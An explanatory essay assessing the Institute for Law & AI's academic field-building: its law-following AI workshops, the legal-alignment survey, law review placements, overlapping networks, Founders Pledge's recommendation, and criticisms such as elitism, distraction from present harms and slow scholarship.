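LawAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence invited scholars to work on the agenda at the *Workshop on Law-Following AI*, held at Christ's College in August 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid part of the cost. LawAI advertised $1,000 for anyone who presented new research. It expected about 25 people, and more than 40 came. LawAI planned for about 100 at the *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026*, at Jesus College in June, and no longer mentioned a fee for presenters in its advertisement.

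Lawfare published a report on the first workshop in May 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It has 32 authors. LawAI's website doesn't give their affiliations beside their names, but other LawAI pages and the acknowledgements in the Fordham article show how some of them are connected to the organisation:

| Connection to LawAI | Number | Authors |
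|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | O'Keefe, Winter, Maas, Tay |
| Visiting or former fellow | 2 | Salib, Thompson |
| Commented on the Fordham article | 5 | Arbel, Boeglin, Caputo, Chan, Frazier |
| Probably outsiders in most cases | 21 | The rest |

Some of the 21 may also have been affiliates or fellows, but LawAI still seems to have brought in a good number of scholars from outside its circle. Signing committed them to little, because the introduction says that individual authors may disagree with many of the report's ideas.

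The participants' criticisms are better evidence that they took the proposal seriously. Some thought ordinary liability would give companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted it because insurers would pay many of the claims, and insurers in the similar field of cybersecurity don't seem to have made their customers much safer. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials, so the authors concluded the case for law-following AI is stronger in the public sector.

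Perfect obedience raised a different problem, because legislators often write rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively, and people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. If millions of agents obeyed every rule exactly, a law could have effects nobody voted for. A designer would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a statute's text or its purpose, which judges themselves disagree about.

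Some participants feared that the idea of a "legal actor" would draw attention away from the companies that build AI systems. Others thought that giving AI agents duties without rights would be unworkable, because a court could not fairly decide whether an agent had broken the law without giving it rights such as counsel or an appeal. O'Keefe and his co-authors accepted the second criticism and called for more work on which rights agents would need, though they still expected agents to need far fewer than people have.

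The proceedings also report that participants generally found the topic worthwhile. The organisers wrote that assessment with people who had chosen to attend, so it is weak evidence of what other professors think.

### From law-following AI to legal alignment

In January 2026 the idea reappeared as part of a larger one. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, surveyed research on using law to decide how AI systems should behave. They divided it into three approaches:

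- AI systems can follow the content of legal rules, as in O'Keefe's proposal.
- They can borrow methods of legal interpretation. A system might use the techniques that judges apply to unclear statutes when its developer's instructions are ambiguous.
- Developers can copy legal structures. The law of agency, for example, has rules for when an employee must ask for clarification or may delegate a task.

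The survey cites the Fordham article but doesn't depend on its most controversial step. Under the first approach, a developer can train a system to act as if the laws for humans applied to it, whether or not they do. Such an agent would avoid fraud when writing an advertisement and respect copyright when building a website. Kolt and colleagues mention new legal duties for AI systems as another option, but say legal alignment doesn't necessarily require new regulation or legal rights for AI. Their version therefore avoids much of the dispute over legal actors. They also point out that existing tests mostly measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and seldom whether an agent obeys the law while doing something else.

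The 17 authors include computer scientists at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, the Harvard law professors Noah Feldman and Jonathan Zittrain, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Few of them needed LawAI's help to get attention, so their participation probably improves the subject's reputation more than another article by LawAI's staff would.

But the paper is not independent evidence that LawAI's idea has spread. O'Keefe is one of its four principal authors. Kolt became an LPP affiliate in 2022, and the other two, Nicholas Caputo and Jack Boeglin, had commented on the Fordham article and helped write the workshop proceedings. When the survey introduces legal alignment as an emerging field, it cites five recent works, four of them by these four people. It also cites older proposals by people outside this group, some from as early as 2016, so LawAI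 joined a line of research that others had begun.

### What a law review placement shows

Since 2024, scholars at LawAI or close to it have placed work in several kinds of publication. These are the clearest examples:

| Type of publication | Work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| General law review | *Law-Following AI*, in the *Fordham Law Review* (2025) | Students |
| General law review | An article due in the *Wisconsin Law Review* | Students |
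| Specialist law journal | Bliss's *Existential Advocacy*, in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics* (2024) | Students |
| Legal website | The workshop proceedings, on Lawfare (2026) | Professional editors |
| Computer science review | The legal alignment survey, through OpenReview (2026) | Expert reviewers |

General law reviews are the best way to reach professors who don't specialise in technology. LawAI's two articles in these journals are an improvement on 2022, but still a small share of its output.

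Students choose most law review articles, so a placement shows that capable law students found a piece original and important enough to print. The authors' credentials may also have impressed them, and one of the Fordham article's authors teaches at Yale. Students can check footnotes and notice a weak argument, but few know enough about AI to judge how agents will behave or whether developers could make them obey the law. The Fordham article could have appeared in the same law review even if most professors thought it was wrong.

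Placing an article in a good law review is still worthwhile because professors are more likely to read and cite it than a think tank's report. The article also reaches the journal's student editors, who spend weeks checking its argument about AI agents line by line.

Citations by unaffiliated scholars are better evidence, because those scholars have less reason to help LawAI. But American law reviews expect a footnote for almost every claim, so an author may cite an article without having thought much about it. A whole paper on one of LawAI's ideas by someone with no connection to the institute is stronger evidence. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) examines the legal basis and technical limits of the Fordham article's proposal, and came out within months of that article's first appearance online. Hernandez Delgado is not thanked in the article and did not co-write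 the proceedings.

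## Whether the strategy has worked, and the case against it

Legal scholars almost certainly write more about AI risk than they did in 2020, when the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) became a registered non-profit. The size of the increase is unclear because nobody seems to have counted the articles, courses, teaching posts and symposia on the subject. Counting them would also be hard. An article on liability for AI agents may be about an assistant that books the wrong flight or one that helps somebody make a pathogen, and readers often can't tell which from the title.

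### Signs of change

LPP had little legal scholarship on existential risk to build on. Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein, the two most cited American legal scholars, had both written books about catastrophes, but Bliss notes that neither connected this work to research on existential risk. Posner argued in 2004 that law schools should train lawyers who understood science and probability well enough to deal with catastrophic risks. In 2021, Winter and his colleagues still found that legal scholars had paid existential risk little attention. Posner's book had not started a field despite his fame, which gave LPP some reason to think that a field also needs jobs, meetings and money.

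Law reviews have since published several articles on large-scale AI risk. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans*, in the *Washington University Law Review*, is about how regulators could anticipate rare catastrophes. In 2024 the *Arizona State Law Journal* published an article by Yonathan Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, who wanted regulators to address AI systems as a whole, not only particular uses. They had presented the project in a general seminar series in November 2023, according to Law Tech Workshop's *2023-2024 Workshop*. Other sessions that autumn covered open banking, damages for privacy violations and the First Amendment, so the audience probably included people who had not come for AI safety.

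The Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence, an annual meeting at Emory University, gives a modest indication of what specialists in AI law find important. Matthew Sag of Emory and Charlotte Tschider of Loyola University Chicago founded it in early 2022. The website of the Legal Scholars Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence lists a best paper for every year:

| Year | Best paper | Subject |
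|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Humans in the Loop* | People who supervise automated decisions |
| 2023 | *Regulating Driving Automation Safety* | Self-driving cars |
| 2024 | *A Right to Be Left Dead* | Digital replicas of dead people |
| 2025 | *Federalism & Algorithms* | State and federal regulation of AI |
| 2026 | *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* | AI agents and whose interests they serve |

None of these is mainly about catastrophe, though the 2026 winner comes close to LawAI's interest in whom an AI agent obeys. The list of participants has changed a little more. An earlier version of the roundtable's page listed 46 people, including Kevin Frazier and Peter Salib, who co-wrote the 2024 agenda on AI safety law. The current version lists 58, and the newcomers include Arbel and Chinmayi Sharma, who also co-wrote the agenda, and Gabriel Weil, who has a fellowship at LawAI. These five are a small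 minority, but they are taking part in the general discussion of AI law instead of holding a separate one.

### Other explanations for the change

ChatGPT would probably have drawn many law professors to AI even without LPP. Sag and Tschider started their roundtable months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so interest was already growing. In 2023 GenLaw, another group of computer scientists and lawyers, held a workshop on generative AI and, like LPP, drew up a research agenda. Its *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* was for researchers following the lawsuits over such systems and for lawyers who had heard of large language models.

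New laws also gave scholars something to write about. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal agencies to assess existential risk and defines it in terms of human extinction. A cautious professor could now write about extinction by commenting on a statute. Practising lawyers have a more immediate reason to learn about AI, because their clients must obey the new rules. UC Law SF's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026) describes a week-long course in which lawyers studied Colorado's AI law, along with privacy, product liability and compliance. Lawyers would need such a course whether or not LawAI existed.

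These explanations apply better to AI law in general than to catastrophic risk. Michele Neitz, who teaches law at the University of San Francisco, thinks many lawyers still have little sense of the large-scale risks because the profession has concentrated on using AI for research and writing. She says this is one reason for her own work in *Michele Neitz*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with its own network of academics. Somebody has to direct the new interest in AI towards catastrophic risk, and LawAI is one of several organisations trying to do so.

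### Other field-builders

In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The following March, Arbel and seven other scholars from the meeting published an agenda that was easier for an ordinary law professor to accept than LPP's. They started from large-scale harm to people's lives and freedom, and did not ask readers to take a view on the far future. They compared AI alignment to the problem of making an agent act in its principal's interests, which lawyers already study.

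They also sorted their questions under eleven headings, from international law to tax, so that specialists could start from what they knew. A constitutional lawyer could ask whether the government would owe a company compensation for shutting down its dangerous model in an emergency, and an antitrust lawyer could ask whether competing developers may agree to pause their work. Arbel and colleagues admitted that the list reflected the views of a small group who had met once.

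They announced the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR) with the agenda. Scholars can discuss drafts there and meet others who work on the subject. According to the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*, Arbel also runs a research and teaching initiative focused on AI safety. Alabama also has an AI Risk Governance Fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave $846,265 to another group, the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which it calls an academic field-building organisation. That is about three times the total of its three listed grants to LPP.

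Around the end of 2023 Arbel, Salib and Frazier also planned a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review. They would offer student editors to pay for the speakers' flights and hotels, hoping this would make a review more likely to accept. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted to fund the plan through Manifund, a website that lets chosen individuals decide which projects get a donor's money. He argued that the symposium would greatly increase the prestige of AI safety among legal academics, but he wasn't sure that any top review would agree to host it. The grant was never made, because other grants at the end of the year had used up Manifund's budget. Funding for an important step in the field could apparently depend on one sympathetic person and on when he recommended the grant.

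### Why credit is hard to divide

The same few people appear in most of these organisations. Salib founded CLAIR, now has tenure at Houston and holds several posts, including one at LawAI, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *Peter N. Salib*. Arbel co-directs CLAIR, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Yonathan Arbel*. The two wrote *How to Count AIs* with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, and LawAI listed it among its own research articles for February 2026. LawAI, CLAIR and two universities could each truthfully report this article as an achievement.

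Frazier was a senior research fellow at LawAI before he became the University of Texas's first AI Innovation and Law Fellow, according to Texas Law's *Contact the AI Innovation and Law Program*. Weil, who studies how liability could reduce catastrophic AI risk, teaches at Touro University and joined another policy group's board in 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*. The overlap extends to the outlets, since Lawfare published both the 2024 agenda and the report on LawAI's first workshop, and three of the agenda's eight authors are Lawfare editors.

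Small fields often look like this, and people who know each other can get a lot done, but it is hard to tell what any one organisation contributed. LPP's own method called for at least an estimate of that. Bliss watched its staff ask what would happen if they did nothing about each proposed project, and one of their internal reports called for specific measures of performance. LawAI does not seem to have published such an estimate for its academic work. It could ask authors which articles they would have written anyway, or compare what its affiliates published before and after joining. For now, it can best claim credit for particular ideas, such as law-following AI, and for the careers of a few people it hired early. The general rise in interest since 2022 would probably have happened without it.

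### Why Founders Pledge recommends LawAI

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations, recommends LawAI mostly for other reasons. Its *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)* argues that lawmakers need legal help to write precise AI rules that can survive a court challenge, and that LawAI fills a neglected gap. It adds that people LawAI trained have gone on to influential policy posts, and that LawAI has given valuable guidance to national and international policymakers.

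Founders Pledge praises LawAI for building a field, by which it means a network of legal professionals who can improve regulation. It mentions no law review article and no professor who changed research subject. It also names no law that LawAI improved, so donors must largely trust Founders Pledge's judgement. The recommendation is a reason to think well of LawAI's policy work, but donors should not assume that it was based on the academic programmes.

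### What Bliss found inside LPP

Bliss's five-month study of LPP's meetings is still the closest account of how LPP made its decisions. LPP let him read internal documents and encouraged him to criticise it, and his university paid for the study. Bliss says in the article that he kept attending LPP's meetings afterwards, but its author note lists only his post at the University of Denver, not his later year at LPP.

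Bliss saw a diagram in which LPP's staff had worked backwards from a world where "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded", a goal they admitted was too vague to guide decisions. One of several chains of steps towards it ran through policymakers who valued research on existential risk. To reach them, LPP would build relationships with officials, encourage its affiliates to take policy jobs, and get to know organisations already advising governments. This chain did not involve professors. Even before it revised its strategy in 2023, LPP seems to have regarded scholarship partly as a way to reach officials.

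Accountability troubled the staff more. They cannot ask future people what they want, as a civil rights lawyer can ask clients. Some doubted that anyone could claim to represent future people. Others replied that future people would at least want to survive and keep their options open. That is a fair guess, but it leaves most policy questions unsettled. One interviewee thought it "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because they are biased toward neglecting unlikely risks and distant generations. Most disagreed and felt answerable to living people too. They reminded themselves that the $5,000 they might spend on an event could instead save a child's life.

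Bliss was most impressed by the culture. Members admitted uncertainty, asked for counterarguments and avoided calling themselves longtermists or effective altruists because they worried a label could make it harder to change their minds. He thought they questioned their assumptions far more than academics do. One member feared members might be too nice to each other to disagree properly.

Several of them also told Bliss that they played down their uncertainty with policymakers, who dislike hearing about it. Most advocates do this, but it fits badly with a plan to influence people through scholarship. A busy official may have only the confident summary, without the footnotes that would let a law professor check an overconfident article.

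### Whether AI risk distracts from present harms

Critics of the wider movement often argue that it ignores people who are suffering now. After the collapse of FTX, Jennifer Szalai wrote in *The New York Times* that scholars of existential risk tend to rank immediate needs below speculation about space colonies and AI. In *The Boston Globe*, Emily Frey and Noah Giansiracusa suggested that technology billionaires like the cause because it falls within their own expertise. Bliss, who cites both, calls the public criticism shallow and inaccurate and notes that it rarely considered the movement's lawyers. He sympathised with those lawyers, but he is right that these critics were not writing about LPP.

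One can still apply their argument to law schools, which hire only about a hundred new tenure-track professors a year. A scholar who spends a career on AI systems that escape human control will have less time to work on screening programs that wrongly reject tenants. Politicians feel the same pressure. One of Bliss's interviewees had heard lawmakers ask how they could think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat", and others found diplomats from poorer countries reluctant for similar reasons.

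LawAI's best reply is that the two kinds of work overlap. Clear liability rules and outside audits can help the victims of ordinary accidents as well as prevent disasters, and a catastrophe that fell short of extinction would hurt living people, probably the poor most of all. The roundtable's prizes also suggest that scholars of AI law have not abandoned present problems. But a rule that applies only to the most powerful models doesn't help the rejected tenant, because a simple program can do that harm.

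### Whether a small elite sets the agenda

Bliss, who is sympathetic to the movement, wrote that it was disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists that he cites, about 70 per cent of respondents were men, 76 per cent were white and 80 per cent were under 35. He thought this might leave them with less appreciation of current suffering and oppression. He also cites *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 critique of existential risk research by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who work in the field, for the complaint that the community is inhospitable to some kinds of counterargument. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the openness he saw at LPP. But people may argue freely about everything except the assumptions that brought them together, so both observations could be right.

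LPP was more international than most of the movement. The dozen or so people at its general meetings came from Africa, Australia, Europe and the Americas. One Kenyan member ran an eleven-week fellowship for about 60 law students in Nairobi. Some of them at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" compared with poverty and corruption, but in his survey at the end they gave people in the far future the highest priority. This shows that the ideas can appeal to people outside rich countries, though the result could also reflect his influence as their teacher, especially since he ran the survey. Since then LawAI has concentrated on American and European law, which makes sense if companies will build the most powerful systems there, but it leaves most of the world with less say.

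Scholarship offers some protection against a narrow elite because anyone can read an article and publish a reply, which nobody can do with a private briefing. The protection is weaker if the same circle also pays the young scholars, runs the workshops and edits the website. Bliss recommended bringing in more people who currently face injustice. He thought this would be difficult because broad movements usually depend on strong emotions and a shared identity, and LPP's members distrusted both.

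### Whether scholarship is too slow

LPP raised this objection against itself in 2023, when it cut much of its slow research because it expected transformative AI sooner. Progress since then has made the problem worse. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the mostly software tasks that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. LawAI's Academic Fellowship lasts at least two years, so a fellow would see

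24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 100.

The best public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the trend holds, they will manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, by the time the fellowship ends. The trend may slow, and success at software doesn't translate directly into effects on society. But even with half as many doublings, models would manage tasks ten times as long as today's.

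Publishing an article adds further delay. Christina Lee's paper on AI agents won the roundtable's vote in 2026 and is due in the *UC Irvine Law Review* in 2027. Bliss finished observing LPP in 2022, but by the time his article came out in 2024, LPP had reorganised its research around AI and turned away from longtermism.

Scholars partly avoid the delay by posting drafts online. They can also choose questions that will stay relevant. LawAI's call for fellows, reproduced in HeySuccess' *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, suggests constitutional law, tax, labour law and corporate governance as well as the EU's AI Act. An article about what today's agents cannot do may be out of date before a student editor reads it. But whether the government must compensate a company for shutting down its model will be much the same legal question when models are far more capable, and an article written two years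 earlier will help a judge who has to answer it quickly.

AI may also help fellows research and write faster, but it won't shorten the two-year fellowship or bring forward the annual round of law school hiring. If governments and companies make the decisive choices about AI before the first fellows finish, LawAI will have to influence those choices mainly through its policy staff, because the fellows will become professors only afterwards, when they can help interpret the results.
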